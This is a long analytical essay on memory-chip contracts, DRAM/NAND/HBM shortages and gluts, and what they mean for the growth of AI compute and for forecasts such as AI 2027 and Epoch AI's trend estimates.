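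Deposits also carry a risk for buyers. In 2023 the Japanese chipmaker Renesas promised a $2 billion deposit to Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon carbide wafers, to secure ten years of supply. Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy in June 2025, and Renesas expected to lose about 250 billion yen. Micron is far more profitable than Wolfspeed was, but its customers are also lending it money through deposits.

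The largest memory buyers are also far stronger financially than SolarWorld. Micron's guaranteed minimum for a year is less than 5% of what Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to invest in 2026. These companies could pay even in a deep slump, so Kyocera is a better comparison for them. AI developers and smaller cloud companies are closer to SolarWorld. Some of them have contracts with memory makers, and others would owe money to cloud companies that do.

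Cloud companies that can pay the contract price still have an incentive to bargain when market prices fall. TrendForce (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and NAND would take 47% of cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These shares are far above the roughly one-tenth of a data centre's cost implied by late-2025 component prices, because they include server memory and storage as well as HBM, and because prices have risen steeply since. A company that spends this much on memory would push hard for a lower price in a glut.

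Sellers would have reasons to consider a buyer's request to renegotiate. A memory maker that sued Microsoft or Google would risk losing future orders, because these companies choose their HBM suppliers again every year or two, and the seller could expect its rivals to offer them a better deal. Foundries and wafer makers faced similar pressure in 2023, and several gave customers more time.

Even if customers eventually pay everything they owe, the money could also arrive too late to keep fab construction going. Hemlock waited more than three years for its judgment, and gas producers were still settling claims at the end of the decade. A memory maker decides whether to cut its spending on fabs within a quarter or two of a downturn.

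None of the terms deals with a change in government policy. In the gas industry, FERC's decision to release the pipelines' customers caused much of the damage. In the chip industry, export controls could leave a cloud company committed to buying memory but without processors to use it with. A buyer in that position might claim force majeure. Courts in the polysilicon cases rejected that argument when prices collapsed, but an export ban that blocks delivery would be a stronger case.

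### The Chinese order cuts

The new contracts had their first test when some Chinese cloud companies cut their memory orders for 2027. According to a TrendForce statement of 25 November, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*, the companies began "reducing their 2027 server DRAM bit demand outside long-term agreements" early in the last quarter of 2026. North American cloud companies quickly took up the supply. TrendForce lowered its forecast of DRAM revenue but still expects 69% growth in 2027, to $1.15 trillion.

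The reasons had little to do with the price of memory. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) lists a shortage of AI processors, high memory stocks and fierce price competition in AI services. 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, adds that the companies have been slow to earn money from AI. A company that can't get processors has no immediate use for the memory that goes with them.

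As expected from the contract terms, the cuts fell on ordinary orders, which buyers can cancel without penalty. Similarly, GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, cut its 2027 DRAM price forecast after some Chinese orders fell, and expects DRAM to hold up better than NAND, according to EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026). However, the two firms may be relying on the same suppliers.

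But buyers would have behaved the same way even if the contracts were easy to escape. DRAM prices were still rising, so a contract with a price ceiling was worth keeping. A Chinese company with more contracted DRAM than it needed could have stored the excess for later or tried to resell it at a profit. Nobody had a reason to break such a contract, so the reported absence of breaches is weak evidence about what buyers will do when the market price is below the floor.

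TrendForce also does not say how large the cuts were, how much DRAM the Chinese companies had under contract, or whether they asked for easier terms on it. Demand from American buyers kept the market tight. If those buyers had been cutting too, the uncontracted DRAM would have had no buyers.

### NAND contracts did not prevent oversupply

NAND had similar contracts, but in the middle of the quarter Chinese companies began to cut their 2027 orders for data-centre drives by more than North American orders rose. TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to fall by 0–5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices for every type of NAND to be falling from the second quarter. It expects the average price in the fourth quarter of 2027 to be 20–25% lower than a year before, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：预计到2027年第四季度 NAND平均售价将较今年第四季度累计下降20%—25%* (2026).

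NAND spot prices have already started to fall after climbing for about 18 months. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) described the drop in mid-November, and Evertiq attributed it to distributors clearing their stocks. Two weeks earlier, suppliers had said that demand remained but prices could rise no further (Han, *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, 2026).

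Long contracts were common in NAND when this happened. Wang reports that Samsung's five-year deals include NAND. Kioxia said on 30 October that it had sold all of its 2027 output and had half of its 2028 output under long contracts, according to FACTA's *NAND再編／キオクシアを襲う中国YMTC／再燃する日米韓「3社連合」* (2026). In September Apple, long known for bargaining hard on parts, reportedly signed a long-term NAND agreement that put guaranteed volume ahead of price. *Apple yields to memory suppliers in historic strategy shift* (Cheng, 2026) named Kioxia as the likely supplier.

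Kioxia can sell out its 2027 output even if prices fall that year, because a buyer can commit to a quantity at a price that the two sides reset later. Selling out is therefore a poor guide to a maker's future income unless its contracts also set minimum prices.

The contrast between the two markets suggests that contracts alone do not keep supply in line with demand. Micron had a larger share of its NAND than of its DRAM under contract, yet TrendForce expects NAND to go into surplus. The difference is mostly due to supply and demand. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that other buyers wanted the DRAM the Chinese companies gave up, but too few wanted the drives. Phone and PC makers can also save money by fitting smaller drives, which reduces NAND demand even if they sell as many devices.

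TrendForce expects output to grow by 25–30% in 2027. The Chinese maker YMTC shipped 14% of the world's NAND in the second quarter of 2026 and ranked third, according to Counterpoint figures that 권 reports. TrendForce says YMTC has become more flexible on price.

Blaming the contracts for the surplus would overstate their role. 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, reports TrendForce's estimate that NAND makers will invest $29.9 billion in 2027, 26.7% more than in 2026. That implies investment of about $24 billion in 2026, only about 7% of that year's NAND revenue. Much of the extra output comes from chips with more layers and more bits per cell, which makers would have adopted even without the contracts.

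Before the Chinese cuts, TrendForce was also expecting NAND supply to loosen. In its outlook for the second quarter of 2026, reproduced in I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, TrendForce predicted a clear shortage that year and little new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. By the summer it thought supply would exceed demand in 2027 as new capacity came into use and consumer demand stayed weak. Its forecast changed within months, so its current one could change as quickly, in either direction.

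TrendForce now forecasts a surplus, but a mild one. It expects NAND revenue to grow 29% in 2027, to $419.3 billion. If the number of bits sold rises 25–30%, the average price for the year will be about the same as in 2026, though prices would start the year high and end it lower.

A fall of that size would probably not bring prices down to the contract floors. TrendForce estimated in August that the price of data-centre drives would rise about 35% in the second half of 2025 and another 235% during 2026, to about 4.5 times its mid-2025 level. If it then fell by 20–25%, it would still be about 3.5 times that level. Micron's floors seem to be around half of the mid-2026 price, at least for DRAM, and its NAND floors may be similar. So a year of falling NAND prices would show whether customers take the volumes they promised, but not whether the floors hold.

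Evidence on volumes should appear in company accounts before it appears in market prices. The guaranteed minimum revenue that Micron reports each quarter should fall as it delivers chips and rise as it signs new customers. If the figure fell by more than deliveries could explain, Micron would probably have softened some contracts or lost a customer. Payments for chips that customers did not take, or deductions from their deposits, would show that the clauses worked. More postponed deliveries would suggest that buyers were getting the kind of relief that wafer customers got in 2023.

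DRAM contracts should face a similar test later. Buyers have been reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 since early in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce research reported in 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). They are worried about US policy on data centres, limits on where advanced chips can go, and a possible change in how Nvidia finances neoclouds. Samsung's head of chip strategy, 김용관, played down the neocloud concern in November, saying that neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market.

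In its central forecast, TrendForce expects contract prices for conventional DRAM to start falling in the first quarter of 2028. It expects the fall in the last quarter of 2027 if server makers cut back sharply and buyers start to use up their stocks. Both dates are close to when Micron is due to start returning most of its customers' deposits.

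## What a memory shortage or glut does to the quantity of AI compute

Cheaper DRAM lets a cloud company buy more computing power with the same money, at least for a while, so a fall in DRAM prices would not by itself reduce the supply of AI compute. A shortage reduces supply immediately, because a chip designer that runs short of HBM ships fewer chips that quarter. A forecaster who watches only prices or revenue can misjudge how a glut or a shortage affects the quantity of compute.

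### Price, revenue and quantity

Nearly all of the growth in memory revenue during a boom comes from higher prices. Micron's DRAM revenue rose 67% in the quarter to May 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut. Its prices rose by a percentage in the low 60s, and the number of bits it shipped rose by only a few percent.

A very small shortage can move prices that far. In July 2026, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) put the year's DRAM shortfall at 1–2%. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reports that the contract price of server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and forecasts a further rise of about 270% in 2026. Together, those increases would bring the price to about six times its mid-2025 level. The shortfall looks small partly because high prices have already made phone and PC makers buy less than they otherwise would.

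Revenue forecasts also combine price and quantity. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow 69% in 2027, and Micron expects the industry to ship a little over 20% more bits. If bits grow 22%, the average price has to rise 39% (1.69 ÷ 1.22), so more than half of the revenue growth would come from higher prices.

Forecasts of the HBM market in dollars are even harder to turn into quantities. Micron's *MU Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, held in December 2025, forecast growth of about 40% a year through 2028, from $35 billion in 2025, which implies about $96 billion in 2028. By August TrendForce thought HBM contract prices could rise 70–140% in 2027 alone. If prices rose 70%, a market that grew 40% in dollars would ship 18% fewer bits. Nobody expects HBM output to shrink, so the price rises have made the December forecast out of date.

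### Why a glut helps at first

Suppose the price of HBM halves and all other prices stay the same. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of what the four largest designers spent on chip components at the end of 2025. The same component budget would then buy 46% more chips (1 ÷ 0.685).

A cloud company gains less from cheaper memory, because it also pays for the designer's profit, the building and the power supply. At late-2025 prices, a gigawatt of data centre cost $60 billion, of which memory for AI chips was about $6 billion. Halving that memory cost would let the same budget buy about 5% more capacity. Memory has become much more expensive since then. TrendForce estimates that DRAM and NAND will make up 47% of capital expenditure in 2026, and at that share, halving both prices would let the same budget buy 31% more.

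Both figures are upper limits. Cheap memory doesn't create packaging capacity, logic dies or electricity, so a cloud company might be unable to buy more compute with its savings. Nvidia could also keep its prices the same and take the difference as profit.

The effect of cheap memory on the quantity of AI compute depends on why it became cheap. If makers built too much, AI companies still have their budgets and can buy more. If AI companies have cut their spending, cheap memory offsets only part of the cut. With memory at 47% of spending and its price halved, a budget 30% smaller would buy about 8% less compute than before (0.7 ÷ 0.765 = 0.915).

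In most past downturns with good data, bit output kept growing fast while prices collapsed. The damage to supply comes much later, from the fabs that makers cancel. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (November 2025) forecast that DRAM makers would raise their capital spending from $53.7 billion to $61.3 billion in 2026, and that this would add little to the year's output. Makers were short of cleanroom space. According to I-Connect007's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026*, only Samsung and SK hynix had room to expand their lines, and only slightly, while Micron had to wait for a new fab in Idaho.

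A fab started in 2023 could have been producing by 2026. But 2023 was the bottom of a downturn, and Micron was cutting its investment. The last glut therefore probably caused some of the present shortage.

If memory makers cut investment in 2028, they would finish most of the fabs they had already started, so output would keep growing at close to its old rate until about 2031. If bit growth then ran at 12% a year for two years instead of 22%, the industry would end up making 16% less memory than it otherwise would have. The 16% gap would remain after growth recovered, unless makers later built faster to catch up.

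Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the memory shortage to ease significantly in 2027 and the market to grow through 2028, with a possible pullback in 2029 as AI applications change (Chiang, *Sigmaintell*, 2026). If makers cancelled fabs in 2029, the loss of output would begin in about 2032.

### How much DRAM makers can add by 2028

While the shortage lasts, supply is physically limited. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow 20–25% in 2026 and by a percentage in the low 20s in both 2027 and 2028. At 22% a year, shipments in 2028 would be about 49% higher than in 2026.

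In 2026 memory makers are increasing output mainly from their existing fabs. TrendForce reports that they are moving to newer processes sooner and switching lines between products less often, because each switch reduces output. New fabs will add output later, but slowly, as Micron's plans show. The dates below come from Evertiq and Platform Aeronaut.

| Micron site | Product | When output starts |
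|---|---|---|
| Singapore, packaging plant | HBM stacking and packaging | First half of 2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan (an existing fab Micron bought) | DRAM | Mid-2027 |
| Idaho, first fab | DRAM | Mid-2027 |
| Japan, expansion | DRAM | Second half of 2028 |
| Singapore, new fab | NAND | Second half of 2028 |
| Idaho, second fab | DRAM | Late 2028 |
| New York, first fab | DRAM | 2030 |

The New York date comes from Micron's more recent plans and is later than the second half of 2028, which TrendForce had reported. Micron is also building a second cleanroom at Tongluo, about the same size as the first.

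Most of these dates refer to the first wafers, and a fab takes many more months to reach full output. TrendForce expects the industry's new 2027 capacity to start ramping up in the second half of that year and to add a substantial amount of memory only in 2028. Even then, Micron's forecast for 2028 is no higher than its forecast for 2027. New processes add fewer bits per wafer than they used to, and HBM takes a growing share of the wafers.

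Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* gives a much lower growth figure. Citing Nikkei Asia, it reports that supply will meet about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. Makers would reportedly need to raise output by 12% a year to close the gap, but Counterpoint projects only 7.5%. These figures can't all describe HBM, because going from 60% to 100% of demand takes 67% more supply even if demand stays flat, and growth of 12% a year adds only 25% in two years. The growth rates most likely count wafers for all DRAM. If so, 7.5% is compatible with Micron's forecast, provided newer processes yield about 13% more bits per wafer each year.

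### A ceiling on HBM growth

AI chips can get more than their share of the new memory if makers move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. How large this shift could be depends on how much HBM the industry makes now, which is uncertain.

TrendForce estimates that HBM and RDIMMs, the standard memory modules for servers, together make up 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026, but it does not separate the two. If HBM is 8%, then at three times the wafer area per bit it would use 21% of the wafers, close to the projection that AI-related DRAM would take about 20% of them in 2026. That would leave 43% of the bits for server modules and 49% for all other uses.

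TrendForce expects the combined supply of HBM and server modules to grow 27% in 2027, from 51 to about 65. It also expects server shipments to grow faster than the 17% of 2026. If server modules grow by just 17%, to about 50, that leaves 14.5 for HBM, about 80% more than in 2026. If each server also gets more memory, less is left for HBM.

Wafer capacity would have to grow about 30% in 2027. Each bit of HBM uses as many wafers as three ordinary bits, so the 2026 output of 92 ordinary bits and 8 HBM bits uses as many as 116 ordinary bits would (92 + 3 × 8). The 2027 output of 122 bits, 14.5 of them HBM, would use as many as 151 (107.5 + 3 × 14.5). If capacity grows by another 30% in 2028, to 196, and the three-to-one ratio stays the same, the amount of HBM will depend on how much ordinary DRAM is made.

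| Ordinary DRAM output after 2026 | HBM bits in 2027 | HBM bits in 2028 | Average HBM growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 17% a year, close to current forecasts | 14.4 | 23.4 | 1.71 times a year |
| Grows 10% a year | 16.5 | 28.2 | 1.88 times a year |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 19.6 | 34.7 | 2.08 times a year |
| Shrinks 10% a year | 22.7 | 40.5 | 2.25 times a year |

Even the growth in the last row is below 2.5 times a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds additions of computing power have been growing. If HBM output grew at that rate, it would reach 50 bits in 2028 and use 150 of the 196 units of capacity. That would leave 46 units for ordinary DRAM, half of its 2026 level. Servers alone use 43 units now, so phones, PCs and cars would get almost nothing.

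These numbers are on the high side for HBM because they assume that makers can buy enough stacking equipment and that the wafer ratio stays at 3 to 1. Micron expects a ratio of nearly 4 to 1 for HBM4E. At 4 to 1, with ordinary DRAM held constant, HBM would grow by a factor of 1.80 a year instead of 2.08.

The ceiling on growth depends on the share of bits assumed to be HBM today. If that share is only 5%, the same freeze would allow growth of 2.46 times a year, almost enough to keep up with computing power. If it is 10%, the ceiling drops to 1.94 times a year.

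Makers would also have to want to switch. TechInsights found in mid-2026 that HBM sold for nearly the same price per bit as ordinary DRAM, so an HBM wafer earned only about a third as much as an ordinary DRAM wafer. If HBM prices rise 70–140% in 2027 and ordinary DRAM prices don't change, an HBM wafer would still earn only 57–80% as much. Ordinary DRAM prices are likely to rise too. According to 鲍, Micron said in September that its 2027 HBM prices would narrow the gap in profit margins, so a gap would remain. A freeze in ordinary DRAM would therefore require AI buyers to pay considerably more for HBM or to make the freeze a condition of their long-term contracts.

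A reasonable range for HBM growth through 2028 is 1.7 to 2.1 times a year. For additions of computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, designers would have to cut the HBM used per unit of computing power by a sixth to a third every year.

### When budgets grow faster than purchases

Cloud companies' budgets suggest much faster growth in AI compute than the wafers do, but much of the extra money goes on higher memory prices. In August 2026, TrendForce forecast that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure would grow 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%.

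For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else, such as processors, networking, buildings and power equipment. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. So if other prices stay the same, they would buy 9% less of everything other than memory, even though their budget would grow by half.

Memory spending would rise 117%, but most of that increase would also come from higher prices. If cloud companies received 27% more bits, in line with TrendForce's forecast for server DRAM and HBM, they would pay about 71% more per bit (2.17 ÷ 1.27). This estimate is rough because the spending figure also includes NAND.

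Computing power could still rise after a fall from $53 to $48. If new processors and networks do 30% more per dollar, $48 buys as much as $62 did the year before. But a forecaster who assumed that computing power would grow by 50%, in line with the budget, would be far too optimistic.

The result depends heavily on the 68%, as the table shows for other shares.

| Memory's share of spending in 2027 | Memory | Everything else | Change in everything else |
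|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | $102 | $48 | −9% |
| 65% | $97.50 | $52.50 | −1% |
| 60% | $90 | $60 | +13% |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | +42% |

The 68% is probably too high. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts for memory in November, after some cloud companies cut their orders. Those cuts would also reduce the companies' spending on memory.

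TrendForce's lowered DRAM forecast, $1.15 trillion, is still well above its May figure of $903.3 billion. The forecast must have risen by more than a quarter over the summer before it came down, so memory's share of spending could easily move by several percentage points before the end of 2027.

A rough comparison with the size of the memory market also suggests that 68% is too high. Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026. On TrendForce's growth rate and shares, their memory spending would rise from about $375 billion to about $815 billion. TrendForce's November forecasts imply that the whole memory market will grow by about $565 billion, so these five companies would account for nearly four-fifths of the increase. They are the fastest-growing buyers, but that would leave little of the increase for anyone else, including the neoclouds.

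Even so, the squeeze is already affecting cloud companies' finances. In July TrendForce noted that some had negative free cash flow, and called their reaction to high memory prices a key uncertainty for 2027. They could raise their budgets again to buy as many chips as planned, or put less memory in each system.

### Getting more computing power from each bit

Server makers have begun to economise on memory. In June Micron raised its forecast for growth in 2026 server shipments from a low-double-digit percentage to the high teens. It attributed the increase to a slower rise in DRAM per server, as customers tried to ship as many machines as possible (Platform Aeronaut). With 20% more server memory, for example, the industry can ship 11% more servers if each gets 8% more memory, or almost 18% more if each gets only 2% more. Micron's forecast covers all servers, most of which contain no AI chips.

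Chip designers can do the same with HBM. The 8-layer stacks that some of SK hynix's customers are considering have a third fewer memory dies than 12-layer ones. Designers can also add computing power without adding memory. Nvidia's Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, as much as the B300, but can do at least twice as much arithmetic.

Cloud companies are instead expected to put more memory on each of their own chips. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that the HBM needed for ASICs, custom processors such as Google's TPU, will grow 35-fold between 2024 and 2028, and that the amount per chip will rise almost five-fold. If both figures start from 2024, the number of chips grows only about seven-fold. Designers who gave each chip less memory than planned could therefore build many more chips with the same amount of HBM, but each would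 be worse at running large models.

Developers can also shrink the models by storing each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. A smaller model also gives the processor less to read for each word it produces. Rounding the parameters makes the model somewhat less accurate, and a developer that already uses 4 bits can save little more memory this way.

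Some changes to model design ease the limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory delivers data, without easing the limit on bits. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few of the groups for each piece of text. If such a model has a trillion parameters at 8 bits each and uses 5% of them at a time, it reads 50 gigabytes for each piece of text instead of 1,000, but all 1,000 gigabytes still have to be held in memory. Developers may also use whatever they save for larger models and longer documents.

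A third option is to use less HBM by moving some work to chips with other kinds of memory. According to Patel and colleagues, SRAM, which sits on the processor itself, is extremely fast but holds little, while ordinary DRAM is cheap and dense but slow. HBM lies between the two, which is why all the leading AI processors use it.

Groq, an AI chip company, built its first processor around SRAM. Each chip holds about 230 megabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model would need about 300 of them. But SRAM is made on logic wafers, and AI chip designers used only about 12% of the advanced logic wafer supply in 2025. Shifting work to such chips would move demand from the scarcest part of the supply chain to one where AI companies can still outbid other buyers. Ordinary DRAM suits work such as reading a long prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. It also needs only a third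 as much wafer area per bit as high-bandwidth memory.

TrendForce mentions a more radical idea, an AI chip with a model's architecture wired permanently into its circuits. Such a chip could need much less memory, but it couldn't run a model with a different architecture.

Most of the industry has so far done the reverse and bought more memory performance per unit of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total HBM bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. It treats the total as a rough measure of the world's capacity to run AI models.

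Epoch AI calculated the total bandwidth by multiplying each quarter's shipments from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei by the bandwidth of each chip. The hardest part was separating Nvidia's H100 from the H200, which has 76% more memory, because Nvidia reports their sales together. Epoch AI modelled a gradual switch from the H100 to the H200 and fitted it to six public clues, such as Nvidia's statement that it had sold 4 million of the two chips combined by October 2025. The 90% interval is 68–75 million terabytes per second for the total and 4.0–4.5 times a year for the growth. The count includes chips not yet installed and does not subtract retired ones.

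Part of the 4.1 comes from starting the count in 2022. A running total that begins near zero grows faster than yearly shipments do. If shipments grew 2.5-fold a year, for example, the total would grow 3.5-fold in the second year, 2.8-fold in the third and 2.6-fold in the fourth.

Still, bandwidth has grown faster than the supply of HBM bits can grow through 2028. If bits grow 2.1 times a year, bandwidth per bit would have to nearly double every year for total bandwidth to keep growing at its past rate. HBM4, the generation now entering service, has twice as many data wires per stack as HBM3E, so it can provide about one doubling. New generations of HBM arrive every year or two, and most don't double the number of wires.

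## How AI compute forecasts and timeline models treat supply

The computing power added each year can keep growing 2.5-fold annually through 2028 only if designers use less HBM per unit of arithmetic. Few AI compute forecasts include this condition, because few treat memory separately. Some forecasters estimate how many chips suppliers can make, and others extend a recent growth rate. In timeline models, compute either follows a path fixed in advance or depends on spending.

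### The AI 2027 forecast and the data since

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, multiplying by about 2.25 each year.

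Dean forecast that the computing power of a given area of chip would improve 1.35-fold a year, as it had in the past, and that the total area of AI chips produced would grow 1.65-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 2.23-fold annual growth in the computing power produced.

Dean based the production rate on HBM and packaging, which he expected to run short. He did not expect a shortage of logic wafers, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. Suppliers had expanded both HBM and packaging about 2.5-fold in 2024 and were planning for growth of about 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean expected them to beat those plans and double their output each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because taller memory stacks and newer packages are harder to make.

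This forecast includes a memory limit and assumes that each unit of computing power will need less HBM. If HBM grows 1.65-fold a year and computing power 2.23-fold, the HBM per unit of computing power falls by 26% a year. Growing computing power 2.5-fold a year would require an annual cut of between a sixth and a third, so Dean's assumption is in the middle of that range.

The stock has so far grown faster than Dean expected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. The January estimate of just over 15 million probably covered sales only to about September 2025. The table extends Epoch AI's figures to 2027 by assuming that yearly additions grow 2.5-fold.

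| End of year | Dean's stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI's stock (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | About 7 |
| 2025 | 18 | About 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 53 if the trend holds |
| 2027 | 100 | 137 if the trend holds |

The figure for 2026 agrees with Epoch AI's finding that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a rate that would raise 20 million to 52 million.

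The difference for 2025 is too small to mean much, because most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The 20 million also includes chips awaiting installation. If installation takes a quarter, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. Dean's 18 million would be too high in either case. The gap in 2026 and 2027 comes from the growth rate and will appear only if that rate continues.

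Spending has exceeded the forecast by more than computing power has. Dean expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the annual rate to approach $1 trillion during 2026. That rate would be higher than the year's total, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, buyers seem to be paying more per unit of computing power than Dean expected, and more expensive memory is a likely reason.

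Dean also predicted that growth in chip production would slow after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year, because AI would use so much of TSMC's advanced capacity that logic wafers would become the limit. If chip efficiency kept improving 1.35-fold a year, the computing power made each year would still grow about 1.7-fold. The forecast includes no delay between ordering capacity and getting it, and no year of overbuilding.

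Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, extends this approach, drawing on Dean's work and unpublished estimates from the AI Futures Project. It projects that global AI compute, which grew 3.4-fold a year in the past and now grows about 2.2-fold a year, will grow 1.25-fold a year by 2031. Measured in electrical power, the projected total rises from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. The AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate was 435 gigawatts by 2030.

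The main limit in this forecast is the supply of EUV machines. About 700 should exist by 2031. If half their output went to AI chips, they could support 390–430 gigawatts, a little above the forecast. But memory makers also buy EUV machines and would compete with logic fabs for them in a DRAM boom.

### Extending the recent trend

Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year comes from measurement, not from a model of supply. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale and companies rushed to follow ChatGPT, and the slower rate began in 2024. An apparent further slowdown since then is not statistically significant and may reflect only the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in its sales when Epoch AI made the estimate.

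A forecaster who extends this rate assumes, like the growers in the cobweb model, that present conditions will last. The data behind the rate cover a recovery and then a shortage but no downturn, because memory inventories had returned to normal by 2024 after the last glut. The data might also miss a short dip in supply, since Epoch AI spreads a company's sales evenly over the reporting period when its accounts don't match calendar quarters.

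*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends current trends to the end of the decade and treats supply bottlenecks as a reason the trends might break. In 2024, Epoch AI had estimated that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, and that electricity would run short before chips. Within about a year of that estimate, packaging and then memory became the tightest constraints. This shows how quickly the order of constraints can change, though it doesn't refute the estimate for 2030.

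### A year of delay for each tenfold increase

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects have longer lead times. Lead time here means the time from planning a new AI model to releasing it, including any construction needed first. A developer that needs a few thousand chips can rent them almost immediately. One that needs far more has to wait for data centres, power plants and eventually fabs to be built.

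| What the developer needs | Scale of investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

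Across the table, lead time rises by about a year for each tenfold increase in scale. This slows growth because nobody knows what the next tenfold increase will earn. Investors would rather pay for one step and see what the product earns before deciding on the next, so they wait longer at each step.

Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had about $15 billion of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have $1 trillion of compute around 2030, but with the longer lead times it would get there around 2035. Adding the extra lead time only once would give a date of about 2032, because $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps from $15 billion. The other three years come from delays accumulating over successive rounds of investment. The delays reduce average growth over the decade from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.5-fold.

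The weak point is the estimated length of the delay, which the article puts at about a year per tenfold increase in one place and eight months in another, while allowing that it could be four months. Developers can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Later evidence supports the lead times more than the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time to build a gigawatt data centre at about two years, and Micron's New York fab should take about four years, in line with the estimate of four to five. But OpenAI's spending on compute is roughly tripling in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the original calculation. Investors have paid for the next round before seeing the returns from the last.

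Epoch AI's argument and the cobweb model both assume that building takes time. In Epoch AI's argument, though, investors hold back until they see results, so growth slows and nobody overbuilds. A forecaster who adopts the delay still has to decide whether memory makers behave like these investors or like the farmers in the cobweb model. The memory makers' spending plans for 2027 look closer to the farmers' behavior.

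### How long leading labs can outgrow supply

A single developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The rest went to other developers, cloud customers, and older uses such as Instagram's recommendation systems.

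If the two companies start with 20% of the total and keep quadrupling each year while the total triples, their share grows by a third annually. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total.

More recent growth rates shorten that period. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year and the two companies still quadruple, they reach 80% in a little over three years, early in 2029. The period would be shorter still if their rivals grew as quickly. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five largest users (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. If all five quadrupled every year, they would need all the compute in operation by the spring of 2028. That is an extreme case, because nobody outside Google and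 Meta knows how fast their AI labs' share of company compute is growing. But fourfold growth may hold for Anthropic, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing at about that rate.

Once the labs hold most of the compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require the whole industry's compute to quadruple too. Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of the world's output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that investors can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that developers would then need until about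 2050 to repeat this decade's increase in training compute.

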